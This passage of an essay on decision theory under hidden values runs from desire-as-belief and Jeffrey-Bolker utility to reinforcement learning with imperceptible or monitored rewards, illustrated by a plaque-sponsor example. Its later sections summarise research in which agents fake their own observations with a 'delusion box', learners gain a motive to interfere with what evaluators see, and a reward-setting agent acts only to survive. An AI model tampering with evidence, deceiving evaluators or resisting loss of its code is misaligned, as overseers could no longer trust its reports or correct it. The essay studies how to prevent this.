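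This is a fair account of news, but it partly depends on where one puts the zero. The sponsor could instead keep the names at 10 and their absence at 0, and let the value of no news rise from 5 to 9. The gap between having the names and not having them is 10 either way, so her choices don't change. *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* criticises Invariance too, but notes that Jeffrey and Joyce accept a thesis that implies it. Even without Invariance, Stefánsson and Bradley can make desire match expected goodness only by letting the contents of propositions about value change.

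Hájek and Pettit had already based their reply on such a change. Lewis's argument needs one fixed Å for each A, but they let Å depend on the agent's current credences and desires. On some theories of ethics, "A is good" works like this. If it means "I approve of A", it expresses one proposition when John says it and another when Mary does, and it can express a new one when Mary's attitudes change. After the executor's silence, "it is good that the names are there" would then have to express a proposition whose credence matches the new desirability of 1/2.

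There may not be a proposition whose credence matches the sponsor's degree of desire. The three remaining cases have a credence of 1/3 each, so the propositions built from them have credences of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Hájek and Pettit acknowledge that a degree of desire can fall between the available credences, and the sponsor would then need to divide the cases more finely. Lewis objected instead that choosing a new Å for every state of mind made the victory too easy, since nothing would entitle us to call Å the proposition that A is objectively good. Disagreement is also harder to explain, because if each sponsor is reporting her own approval, one can call the commission good and the other deny it without contradicting each other. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike can treat a difference in approval as a sign that one of them has made a mistake.

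That may be enough for conversation, but not for redescription. Bayes' rule can raise the sponsor's credence in θ1 when she reads the diary only if θ1 is the same hypothesis before and after. Shifting content suits the word "right" better. Hájek and Pettit consider theories on which the right option is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own credences. In this sense, S is right for a sponsor with a credence of 0.5 in θ1 and H is right for one with 0.7, although both mean the same thing by θ1.

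Bradley and List come closest to redescription. They describe each possible world as a pair of a non-evaluative state, such as the physical facts, and an evaluative state, which settles what is good. They then require the credence in each pair to be the product of the credences in its two parts. If A is purely non-evaluative and Å purely evaluative, the two are independent, and no purely non-evaluative evidence can make them dependent. Both the original thesis and Invariance then hold. The executor's message that A or Å is true mixes the two kinds of fact, so it is not admissible evidence.

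The product rule has a serious drawback, because it implies that nothing non-evaluative is ever evidence about value. If "θ1 is correct" is purely evaluative, a diary, a pang or a friend's advice should not change the sponsor's credence in it. The rule also excludes the case in which S was more likely to etch the names if the aunt cared about them. Bradley and List do not claim that the separation always holds. They present three claims that can't all be true: that desire always matches belief about desirability, that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A is sometimes correlated with its being desirable. Followers of Hume reject the first, those who use the product rule reject the third, and anyone who wants both desire-as-belief and evidence about value has to reject the second.

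They support dropping it with a decathlon example. An athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump would prefer the correct standard of athletic merit to favour jumpers, but she might prefer the opposite if she learned that she was going to run well. Similarly, the sponsor should hope that θ2 is correct if she has hired S and that θ1 is correct if she has hired H. But the example does not show that the value of any complete world changes. "The correct standard favours jumpers" leaves the results open, so its value depends on which results the athlete expects. A world that includes both the results and the standard can keep a fixed value, as each finer state did in the sponsor's table.

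All these replies show at most that claims about value can consistently be treated as propositions, not that any such claim is true. Stefánsson and Bradley mention the possibility that every claim of the form "A is good" is false, as "the present king of France is bald" is on Bertrand Russell's analysis. The construction excludes this possibility by assigning exactly one correct utility hypothesis to every state. A defender can add the hypothesis that nothing matters, but that hypothesis never affects a choice. Someone who thinks that no utility hypothesis could be correct may prefer a decision theory that doesn't require a correct one in every state.

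### Utility without complete states

Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms, needs no complete states. In Savage's theorem, preferences range over all functions from states to consequences. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, an essay that favours Jeffrey and Bolker's approach, objects that this makes an agent rank acts she thinks impossible, such as one that causes a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker start from the propositions the agent can entertain, including propositions about her own acts, and leave out any to which she gives no credence.

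As *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* sets out the theory, each proposition A has a positive probability P(A) and a second number v(A). The desirability of A is

U(A) = v(A) ÷ P(A)

Both P and v add up over incompatible propositions. Suppose the sponsor has hired S and has a credence of 0.5 in θ1. "θ1 is correct" has a desirability of 5 and "θ2 is correct" a desirability of 6, so their v-values are 2.5 and 3. The total, 5.5, is the desirability of her situation as a whole. She can split "θ1 is correct" into a case with the names, where P is 0.25 and v is 2.5, and a case without them, where P is 0.25 and v is 0. The v-values still sum to 2.5. She could then split the first case by the style of the lettering. The theory assumes that every proposition can be split further, so there is no final list of complete states, and P and v only have to add up at whatever level of detail she stops.

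Bolker proved that preferences of the right structure have such a representation. In notes for a symposium on *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker (1998) states the main condition, averaging: if A and B are incompatible and the agent prefers A to B, then "A or B" lies between them. A further axiom, impartiality, makes it possible to compare probabilities. Take two incompatible propositions, A and B, each with a desirability of 5, and a third, C, incompatible with both, with a desirability of 9 and a probability of 0.2. If A has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 7. If B has a probability of 0.6, "B or C" is worth 6. The agent's preference for "A or C" shows that A is less probable than B, because C raises the average more when it is combined with a less probable proposition.

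These preferences still don't determine a unique set of credences. Hájek and Pettit note that several pairs of credences and desirabilities can represent the same agent equally well. For the sponsor who has hired S, we can multiply the credence in each finest case by a factor of 0.45 plus a tenth of the case's desirability, and divide the desirability by the same factor. This leaves every v-value and the ranking of propositions unchanged, but raises her credence that the names are on the plaque from 0.5 to 0.625.

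### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski uses Jeffrey and Bolker's theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent has beliefs about which physical configuration the universe is in, and her utility is a computable function of that configuration. Once the configuration is given, nothing about value remains uncertain, so any moral facts must be derivable from facts about the universe. If her utility depends on beauty, the function must therefore contain a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks.

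Redescription relaxes this view by adding the utility hypothesis to the configuration, whereas Demski drops configurations altogether. He starts from what the agent can think about, and so treats tables and quarks alike, since the agent infers both from experience. The agent's expectations about propositions must cohere, but they need not come from a function that assigns a value to each whole world.

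His main example is a button that is worth 10 if someone ever pushes it and −10 if nobody ever does. A program that computes this utility from the full history of the world would have to search for a push. In a world without one, the search never ends, so the utility function is not computable. An agent can still have a sensible expected utility. Suppose she begins with a credence of 1/2 that nobody will ever push the button, 1/4 that the push comes on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. After n days without a push, her credence that one will ever come is 1 ÷ (1 + 2ⁿ). Her expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. She computes each value from a short formula, without evaluating an endless history.

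A reviewer commenting under Demski's essay doubts how far this generalises. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pushed on day n if the program halts at step n. An agent can compute the probability of any particular first week, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button will ever be pushed, so the expected utility is as uncomputable as the utility function was. The reviewer also argues that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory only hints at how to handle a change of ontology, because it doesn't specify the language of the propositions or how their desirabilities respond to observations. A utility function also doesn't have to take quarks as its inputs, as Kosoy's fixed ontological model illustrates.

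Demski would rather build on logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities even to mathematical claims. It requires only that no simple betting strategy can exploit the reasoner's expectations too badly. Demski acknowledges that this guarantees little. If waiting has some benefit, such an agent may put off pushing the button forever while always thinking it likely that she will push it eventually. Her expectations remain coherent throughout, and no observation ever refutes them.

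Under Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the sponsor never has to find the true utility of a complete state, a demand that made hidden variables look forbidding. She can even leave θ1 out of her propositions. She can give "I hire H and the diary favours the names" a desirability of 9, and "I hire H and the diary favours the ceremony" a desirability of 0. The corresponding numbers for S are 5 and 6. If she thinks the diary equally likely to favour either, H is worth 4.5 and S 5.5, as before, and after reading it she will make the same choice as a sponsor who updates her credence in θ1. For someone who can list the evidence she might get, "θ1 is correct" is, like other latent variables, a compact way of recording how her evaluations depend on what she observes. A person who denies that claims about value are ever true can therefore choose exactly as a defender of redescription does.

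But she still needs the numbers. Without a diary or anything else that bears on the question, the two sponsors who hired different contractors are equally coherent. The plaque and the distant son can't drop out as θ1 did, because the sponsor and the mother care about them and not about a summary of the evidence. Suppose a flight to see her son would lower the mother's utility by 1, but would also raise it by 10 if he is secretly unhappy. She should go if her credence that he is unhappy is above 0.1. Averaging makes the desirability of the flight depend on that credence, but if his telephone calls would sound the same either way, she can satisfy every axiom with a credence of 0.05 and stay at home, or with a credence of 0.5 and go.

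## When evidence can bear on a hidden goal

The mother who hears the same cheerful voice on every call can judge how her son is doing only from her prior. A test that revealed more about him would help her. Many goals that people do not normally see fulfilled can be tested with extra effort or expense, but others cannot be tested at all. The sponsor's goal can be tested only until the spacecraft leaves.

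### Paying for an inspection

Suppose the sponsor is certain of θ1, so the names are worth 10 and nothing else matters. Without further information she should hire H, who is worth 9, and not S, who is worth 5. But suppose she can let S engrave a plaque first, send an engineer to look at it, and still turn to H if the names are missing. Half the time the engineer finds the names, and the plaque is worth 10. Otherwise H takes over, and the commission is worth 9. Her expected utility is

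0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5

so the inspection is worth up to 0.5 to her. After the launch she can't buy one at any price.

Evidence can bear on a goal without being worth anything. The photograph that S sometimes sends raises her credence in the names from 0.5 to 0.8. This makes S's plaque worth 8, which is still less than 9, so she should hire H whether or not the photograph arrives. She might instead get a report that is correct with probability a, whether or not the names are there. A favourable report would make S's plaque worth 10a, so it could change her choice only if a is above 0.9. With a = 0.95, the report is worth 0.25.

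### Goals defined by possible experiments

Reinforcement learning studies agents that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, and it usually assumes that the agent perceives each reward. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) drops this assumption. In one example, Alice lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result, but somebody could check.

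One can replace a hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history, as the translation into observation utilities did. Kosoy points out that this preserves expected utility but not regret, which is how much more the agent could expect if it had known the true environment from the start. For example, an agent might have two buttons and a screen that is always blank. One button gives a reward of 1 per press and the other gives 0, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. The reward before the first press is 1/2, and each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Whatever the agent does, it expects a total of 5. An agent that knew the right button would get 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. After the translation, every press has a reward of 1/2, so the informed agent also gets 5 and the regret is zero, even though the original agent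 is no better at finding the right button.

Kosoy attributes the problem to assigning rewards to states that are only labels in a model. The states that follow the two presses have different rewards but no observable difference, as if Alice cared about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence had no effect on anything. Kosoy therefore defines states by what an agent could observe in them. An *instrumental state*, μ, specifies the probability of every sequence of observations for every way the agent might act from then on. If two instrumental states differ, some policy makes some observation more probable in one than in the other.

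An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a reward to each instrumental state. On Kosoy's first definition, R must be continuous, which means roughly that predictions about the distant future matter less and less, and it must respect mixtures:

R(pμ + (1 − p)ν) = p · R(μ) + (1 − p) · R(ν)

The second requirement exists because no observation distinguishes a mixture of states from a lottery between them. Suppose one box always contains a red card and another always contains a green one. In a third box, a coin toss decides the card's colour when someone first opens it. Nobody could tell the third box from one picked at random from the other two. If the red box is worth 10 and the green one 0, the third must be worth 5.

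The other definition starts from an experiment. The agent follows a policy π that is certain to stop eventually in any environment, and a bounded function r scores the history h that results. The reward of the state in which the experiment began is the expected score:

R(μ) = E[r(h)], when the agent follows π from μ

Kosoy proves that the two definitions cover the same functions. An expected score is an average over histories, so it preserves mixtures, and it is continuous because very long experiments are improbable. For the converse, Kosoy approximates R by functions that depend on a limited number of steps, finds an experiment for each, and combines the experiments by choosing at random which one to run.

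So for every instrumental reward, there is an experiment whose score is right on average, though a single score may be wrong. Suppose the engineer's instrument detects lettering 90% of the time when the names are there and 10% of the time when they are missing. She can score a detection as 11.25 and a failure to detect as −1.25. The expected score is 0.9 × 11.25 − 0.1 × 1.25 = 10 if the names are there and 0.1 × 11.25 − 0.9 × 1.25 = 0 if they are missing.

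An experiment can also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines a machine that wants paperclips and works levers to shape scrap metal inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but opening it makes the machinery inside move chaotically, which spoils the metal. The machine has to learn from occasional looks which lever movements produce paperclips, and then keep the shutter closed most of the time.

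A reward on hidden states is not an instrumental reward if it assigns different values to two states that give every observation the same probability. It also doesn't qualify if it breaks the rule about mixtures, for example by valuing the third box at 0 because its colour is still undecided. The sponsor's reward for the names qualifies before the launch, as the engineer's scores show. If nothing observable depends on the plaque after the launch, "names there" and "names missing" become a single instrumental state, so no instrumental reward function can assign 10 to one and 0 to the other.

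Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on both the instrumental state and the history so far. An agent that forgets the history may be unable to estimate such a reward. The sponsor's observation utility v, which assigned 9 to having hired H, is a simple case. Kosoy notes that, for any policy and any prior, one can construct a reward of this sort that makes the policy optimal, so allowing these rewards rules out very little. Dewey gave a similar construction for utilities over histories.

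### How fast an agent can learn a testable goal

Kosoy's regret bound applies to agents that see every state but don't know what the states are worth. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can tell them apart by colour, but must run an experiment to find out which metal is heavier. In general, the agent knows the rule R and has a prior over how its actions change the states. At the start of each episode, it picks a hypothesis at random in proportion to its credences and then acts as if that hypothesis were true. Between episodes, it runs the experiment that estimates the reward.

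The bound on the agent's average regret per step shrinks as the agent gives more weight to the future. If each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, the average regret falls at least as fast as the cube root of 1 − γ, apart from constants and a logarithmic factor. The cube root is 0.1 when γ is 0.999 and 0.01 when γ is 0.999999. When the agent perceives its rewards, the rate is a square root instead, which gives about 0.03 and 0.001. The bound is larger if the experiment takes longer, the starting state matters more, or the set of possible reward functions is more complex. In the button example, by contrast, the average regret approaches 1/2 as γ approaches 1.

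The theorem assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. That assumption would be reasonable for a sponsor who commissioned plaques every year and could inspect some of them, but not for a sponsor who had only one plaque to launch.

### Rewards that exist whether or not the agent sees them

The sponsor knows what the names are worth but not whether they are there. A household robot may have the opposite problem, if it can see the water it has spilled but doesn't know how bad that is. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) models this case. A Markov decision process is the standard setting for reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. The paper adds a second process, the monitor, which determines whether the agent sees the reward. The robot's monitor consists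 of its owner and some sensors around the house. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody tells it off, but the reward is just as negative as if the owner had been watching. The robot should maximise the sum of all its rewards, seen and unseen, including any penalty for using the monitor.

Parisi and colleagues call two such problems indistinguishable if, under every policy, each finite sequence of observable events has the same probability in both. This is observational equivalence applied to rewards. A problem is *solvable* if a single policy is optimal in every problem indistinguishable from it, and *unsolvable* otherwise. An unsolvable problem is *hopeless* if the agent can't distinguish it from any other problem with the same states, actions, transitions and monitor charges, for example when the monitor never shows a reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision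 Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) describes a hopeless problem as one in which every policy is optimal for some reward function that the agent can't rule out.

By this definition, a problem can be solvable even if a reward stays hidden forever, as long as the hidden value couldn't change the best policy. If the robot has to cross an unmonitored hall whichever chore it does, the value of crossing it doesn't affect which chore the robot should do.

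Parisi and colleagues also state a shortcut, that a problem is unsolvable exactly when it shares no optimal policy with some problem indistinguishable from it. The shortcut fails when actions tie. Suppose a problem has two actions, both unmonitored and equally good. Every policy is then optimal, so the problem shares an optimal policy with every problem indistinguishable from it. But the first action is better in one of those problems and the second is better in another, so no policy is optimal in all of them, and the problem is unsolvable by the original definition.

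In the first experiments, in 2024, Parisi and colleagues compared several ways of handling a missing reward on a grid of nine squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and in two of the three versions some squares carried a penalty of 10. In the first two versions, the agent could choose at each step to see its reward, with a penalty of 0.2 each time. In the third, it had to press a button to turn monitoring on or off, and it received the 0.2 penalty at every step while monitoring was on.

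| How the agent treated a missing reward | What it learned to do |
|---|---|
| As a reward of 0 | Walk over penalty squares unmonitored, and seek monitoring only where the reward was positive |
| As a reason to learn nothing from that step | Ask for monitoring everywhere, and move at random when the button was off |
| As a gap in its estimate of the task's rewards, with a separate estimate for monitoring charges | Take the best route in the first two versions but not in the one with the button |
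| As equal to the average reward it had seen for the same action in the same square | Take the best route in all three versions |

Parisi and colleagues prove that the last method converges to an optimal policy if the agent can reach every state from every other, each reward is sometimes visible, and the monitor never shows a false reward. Learning is slower than with full feedback. When the rewards were noisy, an agent that always saw them learned up to twice as fast.

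The best policy in such a grid leaves monitoring off, because the agent collects the reward at the goal whether or not it sees the reward. But as *Beyond Optimism* (2024) notes, an agent that doesn't yet know where the rewards are has to turn monitoring on first. Likewise, a sponsor who already knew what S had engraved would not pay for an inspection.

### Rewards that are never visible

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that also works when some rewards are never visible. Where the agent has never seen a reward, the algorithm assumes the lowest value the designer considers possible, then aims for the policy that is best under that assumption.

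If the agent assumed the worst about unseen rewards from the start, it might avoid actions whose rewards it could have seen by trying repeatedly. In some episodes, the agent therefore tries to see rewards it has never seen. In the rest, it follows the best policy according to its current model, with the worst value filled in for every unseen reward. The share of episodes it spends looking for unseen rewards shrinks over time.

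The agent can never be certain that a reward is invisible and not just rarely visible. If each attempt has a 5% chance of showing the reward, it takes 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the chance is 1%, it takes 299. After n failures, the algorithm uses

1 − e^(−β/n)

as an upper estimate of the chance that the next attempt will succeed, where β sets how cautious the estimate is. With β = 3, this is about 0.05 after 60 failures and 0.01 after 300. The estimate never reaches zero.

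Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy is nearly the best worst-case policy at all but a limited number of steps. The limit is inversely proportional to the smallest positive chance of seeing a reward, so it is twenty times as large when that chance is 5% as when it is 100%. They show that some such dependence is essentially unavoidable. Their guarantee was the first for a finite number of steps in monitored decision processes.

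In one experiment, an agent had to reach a treasure chest worth 1 on a grid where certain squares carried a penalty of 10 that it could never see. The new algorithm learned to avoid these squares, but the best earlier algorithm kept visiting them because it started with random estimates of their value and never received data to correct them. Across 48 other test problems, the new algorithm did better on 43 and about equally well on the other five. When Kazemipour and colleagues told the agent in advance how a monitor with a 5% success rate worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps. Because the algorithm counts visits to each state, it only suits problems with a limited number of states.

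An agent could also infer a reward it can't observe from rewards it can. Parisi and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner watches it wash dishes but never sees it water the plants. The robot might learn from the owner's feedback in the kitchen that spilling water is bad, and apply this to the plants. This is sensible, but no feedback supports extending the rule to the plants. An owner who kept the plants on a stone floor and didn't mind a few drops there would give the same feedback in the kitchen.

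### What partial observers' judgements reveal

People who judge an agent's work often see only part of what happened and guess the rest, and their judgements reflect these guesses. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues (2024) ask what such judgements reveal about the evaluators' values. They assume that an evaluator compares two episodes by their expected value, given what she saw of each, and makes random errors that follow a Boltzmann model.

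Suppose an evaluator sees only whether a contractor sent a photograph. Her credence in the names is 0.8 if he did and 0.2 if he didn't. Her comparisons show that an episode with a photograph is worth 6 more to her than one without. An observer who knows that she cares only about the names can work out that they are worth 10 to her, because a photograph raises her credence by 0.6 and 6 / 0.6 = 10. But an evaluator who cared only about the photograph, and valued it at 6, would make the same comparisons with the same errors. By the fixed-odds proof, further comparisons would never distinguish the two explanations.

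Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the observer knows the evaluators' beliefs, the evaluators' choices determine the value of every episode, up to an added constant and any changes in value that average to zero under those beliefs, whatever the evaluators see. Restricting the possible reward functions can remove this second ambiguity, just as it disappeared once we knew that only the names mattered. The observer can then learn what the plaque's condition is worth to her, even though that condition is hidden. Lang and colleagues also show that a learner can go badly wrong if it assumes the evaluators saw everything. It then rewards whatever looks good to them, which gives an agent a motive to interfere with what they see.

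The method requires knowing the evaluators' beliefs as well as their choices. An observer who wrongly thought the evaluator's credences were 0.9 and 0.1 would conclude that the names were worth 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5 to her. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe conditions under which a broader model of beliefs can replace the exact one, as long as it can represent everything the exact one represents. They also suggest using the internal representations of large pretrained models to imitate what evaluators believe. This proposal is preliminary, and it depends partly on whether those representations match the evaluators' beliefs.

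### Recovering a hidden variable from observations

Even if observations contain enough information to determine a hidden variable, an agent that learns from them may not recover it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, set out what recovery would require. They consider systems that turn observations into an internal code and then predict how the code will change after each action. Let r(s) be the code for the true state s, let f(s, a) be the state that follows action a, and let g be the system's own rule for predicting the next code. They call the system faithful if

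g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state and action

and if different states always have different codes. The equation means that predicting from the code gives the same result as waiting for the real change and then encoding it.

The equation alone is not enough, because a system that assigned every state the same code would predict the next code perfectly yet contain no information about the world. Requiring different states to have different codes excludes such a system. But no system can meet this requirement if two states produce the same observations whatever the agent does, as may be true of the plaque's two conditions after the launch.

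Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of system on simulations of a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a jointed arm. These are easy cases, since a handful of numbers describes each state and those numbers can be worked out from a few successive pictures. None of the systems was faithful. Two could earn high rewards even though, after a few steps, their predictions diverged from what happened. When the systems learned from pictures, their predictions for the pole departed from its real path within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds. The codes usually preserved positions well but speeds less accurately, particularly in systems trained on pictures, where a single picture shows the position of a pole but not how fast it is falling.

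Success at a task is weak evidence that a system has recovered the variable someone cares about. The researchers could detect bad predictions without knowing the true states, by comparing each predicted code with the code the system derived from later observations. But they needed the true positions and speeds, which the simulator supplied, to check whether the codes contained this information. They used those values to train a separate program to read the positions and speeds from the codes. Nobody has true values for the happiness of a son who hides his feelings perfectly.

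### A variable that may admit no test

Philip Thomas's *Qualia Optimization* (2025) concerns a goal for which there may never be known correct answers to check against. Thomas assumes that artificial systems might have, or come to have, qualia (felt experiences such as pain or pleasure), and asks what should follow if they do. He formulates mathematical problems, modelled on reinforcement learning, in which the quality of a system's experiences counts alongside its performance. Thomas presents the work as speculative.

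To see why testing is difficult, suppose a designer can train a system with rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, or with rewards of 0 and −1. In a task that never ends, subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so a perfect learner would behave the same way in either case. If the system's pleasure is proportional to the reward it receives, the lower rewards make every step worse for it. If its pleasure is instead proportional to the difference between that reward and the reward it expected, the lower rewards don't affect its pleasure once its expectations have adjusted.

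The designer can read every number in the system's memory, including the rewards and expectations. The two hypotheses agree on these numbers but disagree about which of them the system feels. This resembles the sponsor's two maps for the coded pits, where a complete description of the plaque did not settle whether the names were there. If the hypotheses give the same probability to everything anyone could observe, no instrumental reward function in Kosoy's sense can depend on which hypothesis is correct.

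It is not certain that they do. People can report their feelings, and scientists can compare these reports with brain activity. If human pleasure turned out to follow surprise rather than reward, that would be some evidence for the second hypothesis. But it would bear on the artificial system only under an assumption about how closely the system resembles a brain. Someone who rejected that assumption could accept all the data and still hold the first hypothesis.

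### Choosing without a test

The choice is occasionally easy. If the training schemes differ only in the ways described, rewards of 1 and 0 are better for the system on one hypothesis and no worse on the other, so the designer can choose them without assigning credences to the hypotheses. The sponsor could do the same with the contractor who was best under both θ1 and θ2. The choice is harder if a more comfortable scheme lowers performance, or if a third hypothesis favours the other scheme.

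The rule of assuming the worst doesn't require credences either, but it can lead an agent to give up expected utility. In an example from Kazemipour and colleagues, an agent can go up to some gold bars, right to a snake, or left to something it will never observe, which is either a snake or a more valuable treasure chest. An agent following the rule goes to the gold, even if the treasure is really there. In their grid, the gold is worth 0.1, the treasure 1 and the snake −10. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.99 that the treasure is on the left. Going left then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which is 0.79 more than going to the gold. An agent that maximises expected utility would go left whenever its credence in the treasure is above about 0.92.

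A sponsor who is unsure of θ and assumes the worst should hire S, who is worth at least 5 under either hypothesis, while H may be worth 0. She should do so even if her credence in θ1 is 0.99, although H would then have an expected utility of 8.91 and S only 5.01. Someone also has to decide which uncertainties to treat this way and which to treat with probabilities, since her choice depends on it. If she is certain of θ1 but assumes the worst about the plaque, the names may be missing whoever she hires. Both contractors are then worth 0, so the rule gives her no reason to prefer H, even though H is far more reliable.

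In the button example, the cautious policy is to toss a coin before each press to choose the button. This gives an expected reward of 1/2 per press whichever button is correct, whereas always pressing the same button could give 0 forever. An agent that relied on a prior of 0.9 that the left button is correct would press it every time. It would expect 0.9 per press, but if the other button was correct, it would get nothing and never find out.

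Relying on the prior has the advantage of leaving the goal intact. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* illustrates this with a bodyguard robot that can save its client only by stepping in front of the bullets. Under Kosoy's definition, the robot cannot care whether the client outlives it. If the robot receives the same blank observation forever after its destruction, all the states in which it is gone form one instrumental state with one reward. For the same reason, the dying man would be unable to care whether his friend keeps the promise.

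A designer can fix this by allowing many "dead" states with different rewards and telling the robot to maximise expected utility under its prior. The essay considers this a serious drawback, because the guarantees about learning and regret no longer apply. Maximising expected utility does not guarantee any level of performance in the actual environment, and the calculation is intractable in general.

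As an alternative, *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* suggests letting the robot consult an advisor who already has beliefs about what follows its destruction. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent leaves some decisions to the advisor, so it can avoid the irreversible mistakes that the advisor knows about. It eventually acts as well as anyone could with the advisor's beliefs. The essay considers a regret bound for this arrangement plausible but leaves the proof to future work. The bodyguard could then sacrifice itself for good reasons, provided that the advisor's beliefs were sound. If the advisor wrongly believed that a client always survives when a robot jumps in front of him, the robot would jump and, once destroyed, could not discover the error.

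## Whether goals about hidden states remove the reason to tamper with evidence

Some agents have a reason to mislead themselves. A forged photograph of a plaque would satisfy a sponsor who cares only about photographs, but it seems to gain nothing for a sponsor who cares about the plaque itself. Researchers have therefore proposed giving artificial agents goals about hidden states so that they don't tamper with their evidence. The proposal works only if the agent accounts for how its own actions affect what it sees.

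### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings. At each step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box applies the program to whatever the surroundings send, and the agent observes the result.

Ring and Orseau consider four agents modelled on AIXI. A reinforcement-learning agent's reward is part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Suppose the agent assigns probability P to the box existing and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least P per step, while not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), since the agent could get at most 1 if there is no box. The agent will use the box by the time P exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − r), which is about 0.67 when r is 0.5 and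 0.91 when r is 0.9.

A goal-seeking agent, which wants its observations to meet some condition, programs the box to produce the shortest sequence that meets it. A prediction-seeking agent makes the box show something simple, so its predictions are never wrong. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which wants observations that rule out as many hypotheses as possible, doesn't keep using the box, because it learns nothing from a sequence it programmed itself. Ring and Orseau give informal arguments for these claims, but not always full proofs.

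In a further setup, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. If a reinforcement-learning agent can set its own reward, almost the only thing that can reduce that reward is losing the code that makes it do so. In a simplified case, the best such agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive.

The goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on its observations. Dewey's observation-utility agent can also score its own actions, so a designer could penalise it for programming the box. But the designer would have to recognise every action that fakes an observation.

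### Utility on the agent's model

Bill Hibbard proposes a different remedy in *Model-based Utility Functions*. The agent infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and computes utility from the variables in that model. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which he can't see but believes are resting in the kitchen because he can't hear them. He wants them to be happy, so he has a reason to avoid anything that would give him a false picture of how they are. A film also shows him things that aren't happening, but he knows this, and the film changes only his model of a make-believe world.

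The agent scores each history by averaging over the hidden variables in its model, the same method used to translate the sponsor's goal into an observation utility. Hibbard applies this method to an environment with three on/off variables. The agent sees two of them and gets a utility of 1 whenever its guess matches the third. It also has a delusion box that can replace what it sees.

The third variable always copies the value that one of the visible variables had a step earlier, so an agent with a clear view can guess it correctly every time. But the visible variable has a 1% chance at each step of departing from its usual pattern. If the agent turned on the box, it could keep predicting from its last clear view, but it would miss these departures. After a hundred steps, its guesses would be right only about 66% of the time, so the agent leaves the box off.

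If the pattern never changed, an agent that had learned it would no longer need to observe it. Hibbard acknowledges this limit, and also that he argues from examples rather than proving the result for a broad class of agents. His method requires the designer to describe the hidden variable in a way that will match something in the model the agent learns. For instance, an agent meant to keep John Smith healthy has to find both John Smith and his health in its model before the method can protect that goal.

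### An honest photograph and a staged one

The sponsor's case shows how the protection works and how it can fail. Suppose she is certain of θ1 and has hired S, so the commission has an expected utility of 5. An honest photograph shows the names with probability 0.95 if they are there and 0.05 if they are missing. If the photograph shows them, her credence that they are there rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and her expected utility rises to 9.5.

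She could instead stage the photograph by holding a card with the names on it in front of the camera. The photograph would then show the names whether or not they were on the plaque. If she takes this into account, the likelihood of such a photograph is 1 in both cases, so her credence stays at 0.5 and her expected utility stays at 5.

Before she sees an honest photograph, she can't expect it to raise her credence either. Half the time it will show the names and leave her with 9.5, and half the time it won't and will leave her with 0.5, so the average is 5. In general, for any action a,

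Σ P(e | a) · P(names there | e, a) = P(names there | a), summed over the possible evidence e

An unstaged photograph is still worth 0.25 to her if she can turn to H when the photograph doesn't show the names, just as a 95% accurate report was. She would lose this benefit by staging it, so she has a reason not to, as Hibbard's agent has a reason to leave the box off.

An agent with the same goal might correctly predict what a staged photograph will show, but interpret every photograph using the figures of 0.95 and 0.05. It would calculate that hiring S and staging the photograph is worth 9.5, more than the 9 it would get from H. It would therefore choose this plan, although the plan is really worth only 5. The agent has a reason to tamper, even though its utility depends on the plaque, because its likelihood leaves out staging.

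This agent expects its credence to rise from 0.5 to 0.95 whatever is on the plaque, which violates the equation above. A consistent agent would not make that mistake, but it could still be wrong. Suppose it notices that the photograph shows the names whenever it holds up the card. If its model doesn't allow for misleading photographs, the best explanation it can find is that holding up the card puts the names on the plaque. It would then hold up the card for every commission, and its credences would still satisfy the equation.

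An engineer who inspected a plaque could correct this agent. If nobody ever inspects one, the hypotheses "the card puts the names on the plaque" and "the card fakes the photograph" can give every observation the same probability, so only the prior favours one over the other. A goal about a hidden state therefore removes the reason to stage photographs only if the agent's prior and likelihood already lead it to believe that staging fakes the photograph rather than putting the names on the plaque.

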